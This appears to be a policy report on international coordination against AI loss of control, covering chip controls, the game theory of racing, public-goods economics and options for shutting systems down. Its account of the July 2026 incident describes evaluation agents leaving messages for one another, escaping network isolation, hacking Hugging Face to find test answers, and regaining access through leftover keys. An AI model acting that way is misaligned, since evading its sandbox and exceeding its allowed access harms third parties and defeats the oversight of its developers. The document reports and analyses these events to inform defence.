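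Enforcement has been uneven. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Bessent accused the Commerce Department of being late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed to avoid damaging relations with China. A government that uses chip controls as a bargaining tool will sometimes be tempted to relax them to reach a deal.

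Even so, the controls appear to matter. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia this year. They think the controls make it unlikely that Huawei will catch up by 2030. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns against loosening the controls, because if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

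### Two data centres

Comparing individual sites gives a more concrete picture of the lead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on each building. They then used those measurements to estimate how much power the computers could use, and worked out from that which Huawei chips were probably inside.

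Horinger has the compute of an estimated 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre by this measure, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the compute of roughly 1.1 million H100s. Horinger therefore has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute, with a range of about 3% to 12%. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Electricity explains only part of the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power used by the site's computers at 170 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its compute, so it gets about two-fifths as much compute per megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far less than Colossus 2 has today.

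ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the national total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the compute of Colossus 2, which is a single site. The United States' large lead in hardware has so far produced a much smaller lead in models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. The United States could pause for safety for roughly that long before a Chinese developer caught up.

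None of these figures measures safety. A data centre's compute determines the size of the models it can train and the number of copies it can run, but not whether a model follows its developers' instructions or whether a thief could steal the weights. A larger data centre could also run more copies of an escaped system. If the leading country builds dangerous models first, its lead may only determine where the first serious loss of control happens.

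The satellite study also shows how much intelligence agencies would have to do in a MAIM standoff. Cottier and Bye could see cooling fans moving, but their estimate of Horinger's compute still has a fourfold range. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. A government deciding whether to attack would need spies, intercepted messages or inspectors to find that out.

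### Racing and safety research

The argument for a technological lead easily becomes an argument for developing AI faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) examine whether a country should accelerate its AI development to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as the best people in every cognitive field. They focus on national self-interest and argue that racing would be a mistake even for the likely winner.

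Supporters of racing usually assume that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it could dominate everyone else. They also assume that it matters greatly which country wins, and that rivals are racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with the scores in the middle column of the table below. They stress that only the order of the scores matters. For illustration, the last column treats the scores as amounts and adds a danger that everyone shares. Each country loses 1.5 points if one of them races and 3 if both do.

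| What happens | Score for a country, without the shared danger | Score with the shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | −1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | −1.5 |

With the danger included, a country does better to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race only if its rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly concede that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and argue that a country's behaviour affects its opponent's. A government that announces a race may therefore prompt its rival to race too. A larger shared danger would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, while a small one would leave the original dilemma intact.

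Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about takeover by a misaligned AGI, misuse of an obedient one by whoever controls it, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems. They also worry about preventive war, since a country that expects its rival to gain lasting dominance has a reason to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues count on the fear of such attacks to keep states cautious. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would accept deterrence only in a carefully designed form, and they put more weight on cooperation. They also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate the losers completely, which makes winning less valuable.

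Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Supporters reply that alignment researchers need advanced models to study, and that such models could do some of the research themselves. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too. This is a reasonable argument for building more capable models, but a weaker one for building them as fast as possible. A developer could train an advanced model and then spend a year studying it before training the next, but in a close race it would have to start on the next model almost immediately.

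## How much one country's measures achieve alone

A government that doubts its rivals will cooperate still has to decide how much to spend at home, which depends on what the spending would achieve if no other country followed. Gruetzemacher warned that many measures may have little effect unless countries adopt them worldwide. His warning concerned the measures that keep control recoverable, such as robots that stop working unless they receive a fresh permit, and not the food and power reserves that help people through a shutdown. The economics of public goods helps to explain why the two kinds of measure differ.

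### Weakest links, sums and best shots

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analysed two other rules. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, just as a sea wall around an island lets water in at its lowest stretch however high the rest is. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when ten laboratories look for a vaccine and one finds it.

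The rule affects how tempting it is to leave the work to others. A landowner who neglects his stretch of the sea wall floods himself along with his neighbours, so he has good reason to match what they build. A laboratory's sponsor can hope that somebody else will pay for the vaccine. Hirshleifer showed that people fall short of the ideal amount by less for a weakest-link good than for an ordinary additive good, and by more for a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

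Scott Barrett, an economist then at Johns Hopkins University, applied these categories to international problems in a chapter of *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), a volume from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. Cuts in greenhouse gases are additive, since only the total matters. The polio vaccines were best-shot goods, because a private American foundation funded the research and the whole world uses the results. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because an infection that survives in one country can return to all the others.

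Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in the weakest-link category. He thinks each country is likely to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines, because it cannot rely on the others to prevent an attack.

Many real cases fall between the extremes. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) also covers "weaker-link" goods, for which the lowest contributions have the most effect but the others still have some.

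### Where the AI measures fit

Hirshleifer and Barrett did not write about loss of control, so the classification below is an interpretation, and some measures could reasonably fit other categories.

| Measure | Closest type | What a country gets by acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Permits for autonomous robots | Weakest-link | Its own robots are harder to capture, but an AI system can use robots abroad |
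| Ability to shut down data centres | Weakest-link | It can stop the copies on its own territory |
| Monitoring of compute and incidents | Additive | A view of its own share of the world's compute |
| A method for detecting escaped models | Best-shot | The full benefit, which other countries can share |
| Food reserves and equipment for restarting the grid | Mainly national | Most of the benefit |

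Robot permits can provide some protection even if not every country requires them, so they are not a pure weakest-link good. An AI system that captured the robots in one country with lax rules could use them to build more, but it would start with fewer machines than if no country required permits. That might give people time to respond. Similarly, closing most data centres slows an escaped system down even if it survives in the rest.

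Monitoring is additive only if the AI system's behaviour doesn't depend on which data centres are monitored. In that case, a country with 2% of the world's compute can add two percentage points to the share under observation. A system that could identify which data centres report to the authorities would avoid them, and monitoring would become more like a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest section.

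One country has the best chance of protecting everyone by developing a detection method. If a laboratory works out how to recognise an escaped model from its network traffic, for example, it can give the method to every government at little cost. Hirshleifer's result suggests that governments will spend too little on such work because each can wait for another to do it. But Barrett points out that a single country will often pay for all of the work if its own benefit exceeds the cost. The United States hosts more AI developers and data centres than any other country, so it probably has enough at stake to fund this research alone.

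Food reserves mostly protect the people who pay for them, and each country knows its own needs best. Gruetzemacher, for example, mentions that natural gas supplies could be especially vulnerable in cold countries in winter. Other countries also benefit a little, because a well-prepared government will be quicker to order a shutdown.

A physical disconnect at a power station belongs in two rows of the table. It can prevent an AI system from using control of the local grid as a threat, which is a national benefit because it doesn't depend on what other countries do. It can also cut power to the copies of the system that run on that grid, but this is a weakest-link benefit because copies in other countries can keep running unless they are cut off too.

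If Barrett's reasoning about bioterrorism also applies to AI, governments acting alone will prefer reserves to robot permits. That would be sensible for each government, since reserves benefit a country whatever its neighbours do. But reserves do not block any of the routes by which an AI system could permanently escape human control.

### Twenty countries, twenty routes

Suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty countries, and an AI system can make its escape irrecoverable if it finds a usable route, such as a robot factory without permits, in any one of them. If each country independently has a 5% chance of leaving a route open, the chance that all twenty are closed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 64%.

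| What countries do | Chance that at least one route is open |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64% |
| One country closes its route completely | 62% |
| Ten countries close their routes completely | 40% |
| All twenty halve their own risk | 40% |
| Nineteen countries close their routes completely | 5% |

A country that acts alone lowers the danger by only about two percentage points, even if its measures are perfect. Modest improvements in every country lower it by 24 points, as much as perfect security in half of them. These figures quantify Gruetzemacher's warning, which is largely right for pure weakest-link measures.

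The benefit of acting also grows as more countries act. The first country to close its route lowers the risk by two points, and the last lowers it by five.

The chance of an open route depends heavily on whether the locks fail independently. If all twenty countries instead used the same lock, which had a 5% chance of failing everywhere and otherwise worked everywhere, the chance of an open route would be only 5%. However, a country that replaced its own lock with a perfect one would not reduce that chance, because the other nineteen routes would still be open whenever the common lock failed. Real failures probably fall between these two cases, since countries buy much of the same software and equipment but install and guard it differently.

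Some countries are also less careful than others. Suppose one of the twenty has a 40% chance of leaving its route open and the other nineteen have a 2% chance each. The chance that at least one route is open is then 59%. Completely closing one careful country's route lowers that chance by less than a percentage point, while closing the careless country's route lowers it to 32%. A careful government that wants to reduce the danger should therefore spend its next million on the careless country's factories rather than its own, if the careless country allows it.

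*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) explains that some countries could not eliminate smallpox without help, so eradication depended on other countries paying for it. Theory suggested that they would pay willingly. An earlier chapter by Barrett puts the extra cost of eradication at about $100 million over ten years and the benefit at $1.35 billion every year. The campaign eventually succeeded, but the money was hard to find and it nearly failed.

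The countries that needed help to eliminate smallpox also wanted to eliminate it. With AI, the country with the weakest safeguards might be a rich one whose government could afford every safeguard but considers them unnecessary, and aid would not change that view.

### Why a country might wait

In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal study what happens when people can protect themselves against a danger but others can still pass it on to them. They begin with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that doesn't. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie. The bag that held it had started its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

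In their numerical example with two airlines, an explosion costs 1,000. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing a plane to one of its own bags and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline. Screening costs 185. The table gives one airline's expected cost, including any screening.

| | The other airline screens | The other airline doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | 185 | 285 |
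| It doesn't screen | 200 | 280 |

Screening leaves an airline 15 better off if the other airline also screens, but 5 worse off if it doesn't, because a bag transferred from the other airline may destroy the plane anyway. So both airlines may screen or neither may, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. Each would be 95 better off if both screened than if neither did.

Adding more airlines changes this surprisingly little. With twenty airlines and the same probabilities, an airline would still pay up to 181 for screening if none of the others screened, compared with 200 if they all did. A bomb can explode only once, so the more airlines there are, the less likely any particular one is to receive it.

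Unlike the bomb, a computer virus copies itself. With the same numbers and twenty computers on a network, an owner would pay up to 200 for protection if everyone else had it, but only 27 if nobody else did. As the network grows, the second figure falls towards zero. An escaped AI model can also copy itself, so in this respect it is more like the virus than the bomb.

Kunreuther and Heal treat the probabilities as fixed, though they acknowledge that terrorists may respond to new security measures. A capable AI system would probably also look for the easiest target. If the damage stays where the attack happens, a country has an extra reason to protect itself, because the attacker will go elsewhere. But diverting the attacker doesn't help if the result is an irrecoverable loss of control, which would eventually reach the protected country too.

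One airline, El Al of Israel, got around the problem by screening the bags that other airlines transferred to it. A country can similarly protect itself by securing its own water supply, but border checks cannot stop an AI system from building robots on another continent.

### How much confidence it takes

Suppose a permit scheme for robots costs each country that adopts it 2, and brings each a benefit of 10 only if every country adopts it. With two countries, each one's expected gain from adopting is 10*p* − 2, where *p* is its confidence that the other will adopt too. Adopting is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%, which is a low threshold.

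With nineteen partners, all nineteen have to adopt. If they decide independently and the country has the same confidence *p* in each, it needs

*p*¹⁹ > 0.2,

so *p* must be above about 92%. A government that was 90% sure of each partner might think it had a solid coalition, yet the chance that all nineteen would adopt is only 14%, and it would do better to stay out.

Assuming that governments decide independently may make adoption look harder to justify than it is. If a single frightening incident would persuade all nineteen governments at once, the country needs only 20% confidence that such an incident will happen. If 1 of the 10 units of benefit arrives whatever the others do, perhaps because the permits also stop ordinary criminals from hijacking robots, the required confidence in each partner falls to 89%. If the domestic benefit is more than 2 units, the country should adopt without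 waiting for anyone. Supporters of starting at home can use this argument even for weakest-link measures, but only for those whose domestic benefits alone justify adoption.

Governments also know more about their own costs than about others'. Barbieri and Malueg analysed weakest-link goods under that condition in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*. They found that several outcomes are possible even when participants start out alike, and that the best of them is still inefficient.

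All this makes cooperation fragile, but a country that is certain its partners will adopt has no reason to cheat, because it gains 8 by adopting and nothing by staying out. Economists call this an assurance problem, as opposed to a prisoner's dilemma. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* gives the example of an apartment house in which everyone has installed sprinklers, so nobody has any incentive to take theirs out.

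Shared monitoring may be harder to sustain, although no single country can ruin it. Suppose monitoring costs each of the twenty countries 2, and each country's effort is worth 1 to every country, including itself. If all take part, each comes out 18 ahead, but any one of them could stop, save 2 and lose only 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which calls for some penalty for dropping out, whereas an assurance problem calls mainly for good evidence that the others are doing their part.

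Barrett tells the two apart by asking whether the last country would want to act once every other country had. The last country with smallpox would want to eliminate it, because it could then stop vaccinating. The answer is less certain for robot permits. A government that considers loss of control a fantasy may value the benefit at less than the cost of 2, and it would refuse even if it were the last. Another might earn more from hosting unrestricted robotics than the 8 it would gain by joining, which would bring back the incentive to cheat. The permits are an assurance problem only among governments that take the danger seriously and would not profit greatly from ignoring it.

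### Whether a small group is enough

Treating the twenty countries as equal is a simplification, and in practice a few matter much more than the rest. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* defines a "minimum critical coalition" as the smallest group whose members, by protecting themselves first, can tip everyone else into doing the same. It shows that this is also the cheapest group that can do so. In the two-airline example, the coalition is a single airline, because once it commits to screening, screening becomes worthwhile for the other.

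A small group might also be enough, without persuading anyone else, if it controls most of something AI systems need, most obviously compute. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired worldwide since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

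For measures aimed at the largest systems, these figures are strong evidence against Gruetzemacher's argument. Training a frontier model takes an enormous cluster, and few sites can house one. If the United States and China both required circuit breakers in large data centres, most of the world's training capacity would have them, whatever other governments decided. The United States could cover most of that capacity alone.

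Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If 18% of that is outside the United States and China, the rest of the world has the equivalent of about three million H100s, enough for nearly 200,000 clusters of 16 chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of the AI chips that cloud companies rent out, which divides the world into a "Compute North" with enough hardware to develop AI, a "Compute South" whose hardware mainly serves to run existing models, and a "Compute Desert" with almost none. Countries in the North could limit training on their own, but they would need the South's cooperation to hunt down the copies of an escaped model.

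It is also not obvious which government controls a given data centre. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) compares where AI companies have their headquarters with where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the supply chain, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four. Neither being home to the company nor hosting its operations is enough to give a government control. For an American-owned data centre in Malaysia, a coalition might need the US government to give orders to the company and the Malaysian government to let inspectors into the building.

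Countries outside a coalition can also undermine it. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Trade statistics rarely match exactly, but smuggling would explain a gap this large. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The true figure could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. These chips got past export controls that the United States was trying hard to enforce, so a small coalition should expect some chips to be smuggled through countries outside it.

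### Open-weight models and home computers

The case for a small coalition also assumes that dangerous models stay with the few companies able to train them, and open-weight models weaken that assumption. In November 2026 the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month investigation, which found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples of companies that use these models.

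The most important finding for loss of control came in September 2026, when an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself, about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Removing the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in compute. The committees conclude that, in cybersecurity at least, nobody can still assume that Chinese models are safely six months behind.

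They also describe a series of break-ins at large South Korean banks that autumn. The attacker reportedly used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Although this was misuse rather than a loss of control, it shows that a model released in one country can quickly cause serious trouble in another, whatever rules the second country has for its own developers.

The chairmen's political aim is to reduce American dependence on Chinese technology, and one of their main recommendations is to build an American alternative. A model's nationality makes little difference to the risk of losing control, because an American model with open weights would be just as easy to copy and just as hard to recall. Ahmed reports a possible American lead of up to nine months, which may still give a country that hosts the leading private models some time in which its own rules cover the most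 dangerous systems. In hacking, that period seems to have been about five months.

Widespread use of the same models also makes failures more correlated. If companies in twenty countries run renamed versions of one model, a hidden flaw may appear in every version at once, and officials may not know that the systems are related. A country could secure every system it knew about and still miss a copy in its hospital software.

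Smaller models further reduce the importance of large data centres. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4, one of the leading models in mid-2025, on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Compressed to four bits each, its 32 billion weights take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card. The smaller model may still be less capable overall, and nobody has shown that a model of its size could cause a loss of control. But if models that run on home computers gain dangerous abilities, controlling only data centres won't be enough, however many governments take part.

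A small group of governments could still do a great deal about models that do not exist yet. Very few companies can train an open-weight model near the frontier, and almost all of them are in the United States or China. China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, though for commercial and strategic reasons. If both governments limited such releases, they could prevent the next model from spreading without other countries' agreement, but they could not recall models already released. Barrett recounts that health officials gave up trying to eradicate yellow fever when they discovered that monkeys in the forests of Brazil also carried it and could reinfect people even after the cities had been cleared. Privately stored copies of open-weight models pose much the same problem, because a model could spread again from them after public copies had been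 removed.

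## Whether an escaped system can be contained without joint action

If a stored copy of an open-weight model, or an unreleased model in a developer's laboratory, began to act outside anyone's control, somebody would have to find and stop it. The closest case so far is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which two companies ended by acting on their own computers.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, got past the controls that separated them from the internet, and went looking for the answers. Most of this activity came from agents running on a research model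 that OpenAI never intended to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200 in the week of the attack.

The dates below come from a technical report by OpenAI and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
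| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected system offline, closes the routes it knows about and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into part of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected an intrusion by AI agents and reported it to law enforcement. It does not know whose they are. |
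| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads the company to the agents, and it begins to stop the evaluation. |
| 20–21 July | The two companies connect their investigations, and OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's teams report that they have shut down everything running on that family of models. |
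| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more version still running and shuts it down. |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, with the help of an AI model that sorts its security alerts. The company closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems before the two teams made contact. OpenAI later found that the automatic review system in its commercial products would have flagged many of the agents' actions, but it was not running during the tests.

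Identifying the source took about a week, although both companies are American and were willing to cooperate. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another service, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware.

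The main companies, OpenAI in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, fell under US jurisdiction (Outlook Business, *OpenAI's AI models escaped a safety test and hacked Hugging Face*). Alabama's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and 15 state attorneys general demanded that it preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). The incident was also reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future ones may not be, according to Herbosch (2026, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*).

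Nobody was directing the agents during the attack, so the incident arguably meets half of the Safety Report's definition of loss of control. But the definition also requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, and it was neither. The model ran on OpenAI's own computers, and the company could stop it by ending the evaluation and locking away the weights. The agents were also trying to pass a test and had no apparent plan to stay free. Even so, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The agents had been back on the internet for 11 days when OpenAI found them. A system trying to survive could have used that time to copy itself elsewhere, if it had also been able to reach its own weights.

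### What a government can order

A government with the right laws could have ordered every step the two companies took. It can tell a developer to stop a model, a cloud company to isolate a server, or a utility to cut power to a building. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the incident. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical ability to throttle their systems. A switch that works on a developer's own servers can't stop a stolen copy running elsewhere.

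Governments can cut off national networks. During the mass protests of January 2011, Egypt's government had the main internet providers take almost all of the country offline within hours, and the shutdown lasted about five days. Egypt had few providers, which made this easier than it would be in a country with hundreds.

These powers are weaker outside a government's own territory. A government can press a domestic company to switch off its data centre abroad, but it needs the host country's permission to send anyone into the building. It can cut its own links to foreign networks, but copies of the AI system in other countries could still communicate with each other. It can close satellite ground stations on its territory and give orders to domestic satellite operators, but foreign operators' satellites would continue to serve other countries.

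A government would struggle to clear an escaped system from consumer devices even in its own country. It could order internet providers to disconnect every household, but finding a hidden piece of a model would mean searching millions of phones and computers. Abroad, it would have to hack the devices itself or rely on other governments to search them.

### Vermeer's global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use quickly, worldwide and by itself if a rogue AI had spread across the globe and was about to cause a catastrophe: an internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse and specialised defensive AI. Its findings are mostly discouraging, but they do not cover local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

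An internet shutdown would make it harder for an escaped AI to spread and for its copies to coordinate. Networks exchange announcements of which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone companies withdrew their announcements at the same time, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but Vermeer thinks most of those companies are outside the United States.

The domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, may be an easier target. Twelve organisations run its central servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, many computers keep local copies of the directory, so if these servers were shut down, it would take about a day for most lookups to fail. An AI system could also avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses itself.

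Vermeer judges that physically disconnecting the whole internet is infeasible. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any such shutdown would also harm financial systems, emergency services and the control systems of critical infrastructure. It would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it, and they would have to organise that work without the internet.

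An electromagnetic pulse would be far more destructive. The United States would detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, and the pulses would induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 detonations. The effect on computers is very uncertain. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, so data centres might survive an attack that wrecked the power grid that people would need to fight back. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option.

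Defensive AI would cause less collateral damage. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. But the rogue AI might find and use any off switch that people built into these programs. He also describes hunter/killer systems, which could run on entire data centres while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for hardware. This advantage might make up for the limits that keep these systems under human control. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, though they remain highly speculative.

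Defensive AI has already proved useful in a more modest role. Hugging Face used it on its own systems to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. By contrast, a program that pursued a rogue AI around the world would have to break into computers in other countries, with or without those countries' consent.

Vermeer's findings suggest that no country can reliably stop a globally distributed system by itself, which supports joint action. He argues that governments would have to rely on fast local and national measures coordinated with partners, and that they could do this only if they had planned it before the crisis.

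### What a coordinated shutdown would require

In a coordinated shutdown, each government would give the orders on its own territory. Every participant would therefore need a law that lets a named official disconnect private data centres and networks, and that settles who pays for the losses. A country that had to pass such a law during the emergency would probably be too late to help.

Governments would also have to agree on what triggers a shutdown. A workable trigger might be finding the same unauthorised model in two countries, since that shows it has spread and gives each government evidence to examine.

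Confirming an incident is harder when nobody knows who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, in which attributing the attack was key to shaping the international response. A government that mistakes a rogue AI for a foreign intelligence service may prepare to retaliate against the country whose help it needs. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not which model they used or who was running them.

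Countries have to act at nearly the same time because a model can move from one to another. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If one country disconnected its data centres at noon and its neighbour waited until one o'clock, the system would have had time to move to the neighbour and then to a third country.

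Restarting networks may be the hardest part to agree on. Gruetzemacher's warning against restoring them too early came true on a small scale at OpenAI. The company cleaned up its system on 5 and 6 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were online again the next day. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access.

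A copy of the system that survived in one country could spread back to the others. If ten countries each had a 95% chance of having removed every copy, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one copy had survived. Each government would also be tempted to restart early, because staying offline would hurt its own citizens and other countries would share the risk of reconnecting. Gruetzemacher suggests bringing computers back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. An agreement could let each country restore isolated essential services first and reconnect its data centres to foreign networks only after experts from other member countries had examined the evidence that every copy was gone.

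### Stock markets and power grids

Gruetzemacher offers the circuit breakers in stock markets and power grids as models. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, they close for the day. When demand on a power grid exceeds supply, the frequency of the current falls, and relays that detect the drop automatically disconnect some customers to keep the whole grid from failing.

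Circuit breakers on a power grid can work across borders. In November 2006, a German company switched off a power line over a river so that a cruise ship could pass, and the resulting overloads split the European grid into three parts. Relays in several countries cut off more than 15 million households without any government having to ask another for permission. Engineers reconnected the three parts in under 40 minutes.

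The relays could respond because each one measured the frequency directly, and grid companies had agreed in advance what to do when it fell. No comparable measurement reveals that an AI system has escaped. Unusual network traffic or heavy use of chips may have an innocent explanation, and a few copies might cause neither. Stock-market halts bind only the exchanges under the same rules, so investors can go on trading related assets abroad. An AI system could likewise keep running in a country that had no circuit breaker.

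An adversary can also prepare for a limit it knows about. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a trading halt at a 5% fall and a full-day closure at 7%. Investors rushed to sell before the halt, the market closed early twice in four days, and the regulators suspended the rule. A hostile AI system might keep its activity just below the limit, or move its copies before reaching it. This supports Gruetzemacher's view that circuit breakers work better against accidents than against adversaries. A shared breaker for AI trading agents that operate on several exchanges seems realistic, since the exchanges can already measure prices and stop trades.

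### Acting before everyone agrees

Even a partial internet shutdown by one country may help. A rogue model that doubled its copies every six hours would go from one copy to 4,096 in three days. If disrupting the main networks stretched the doubling time to 24 hours, it would have only eight. The United States could probably cause much of this disruption alone, because it has most of the world's AI compute and some of the largest exchange points. However, Gruetzemacher expects the system would still spread globally. A slower internet would also slow the people hunting for it.

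Waiting for unanimous consent could waste the time gained. If ten governments decided independently and each had a 90% chance of answering within six hours, the chance that all ten answered in time would be only about 35%. An agreement that requires every member's approval during the emergency could therefore protect people less than one that lets each member act at home immediately and tell the others.

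Acting on foreign infrastructure without consent is much more dangerous. A cyberattack meant to stop a rogue AI would look the same to the country that owns the data centre as the sabotage that some strategists recommend against rivals. The attacker might be telling the truth about the AI, but the other government would have little time to check and good reason to be suspicious. Bombing the data centre would be an act of war, whatever the motive.

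Governments could reduce this problem by giving limited consent in advance. For example, a country might promise to isolate any server that a partner identifies with agreed evidence, while its own officials control the disconnection. This would depend on contact between technical staff as well as leaders. Yang (2026) argues in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that the Cold War hotline is a poor model for most AI risk. Nuclear weapons belong to a few states, which have a chain of command and know where their weapons are. But a government that receives a call about a rogue AI may not know that the AI is on a server in its country.

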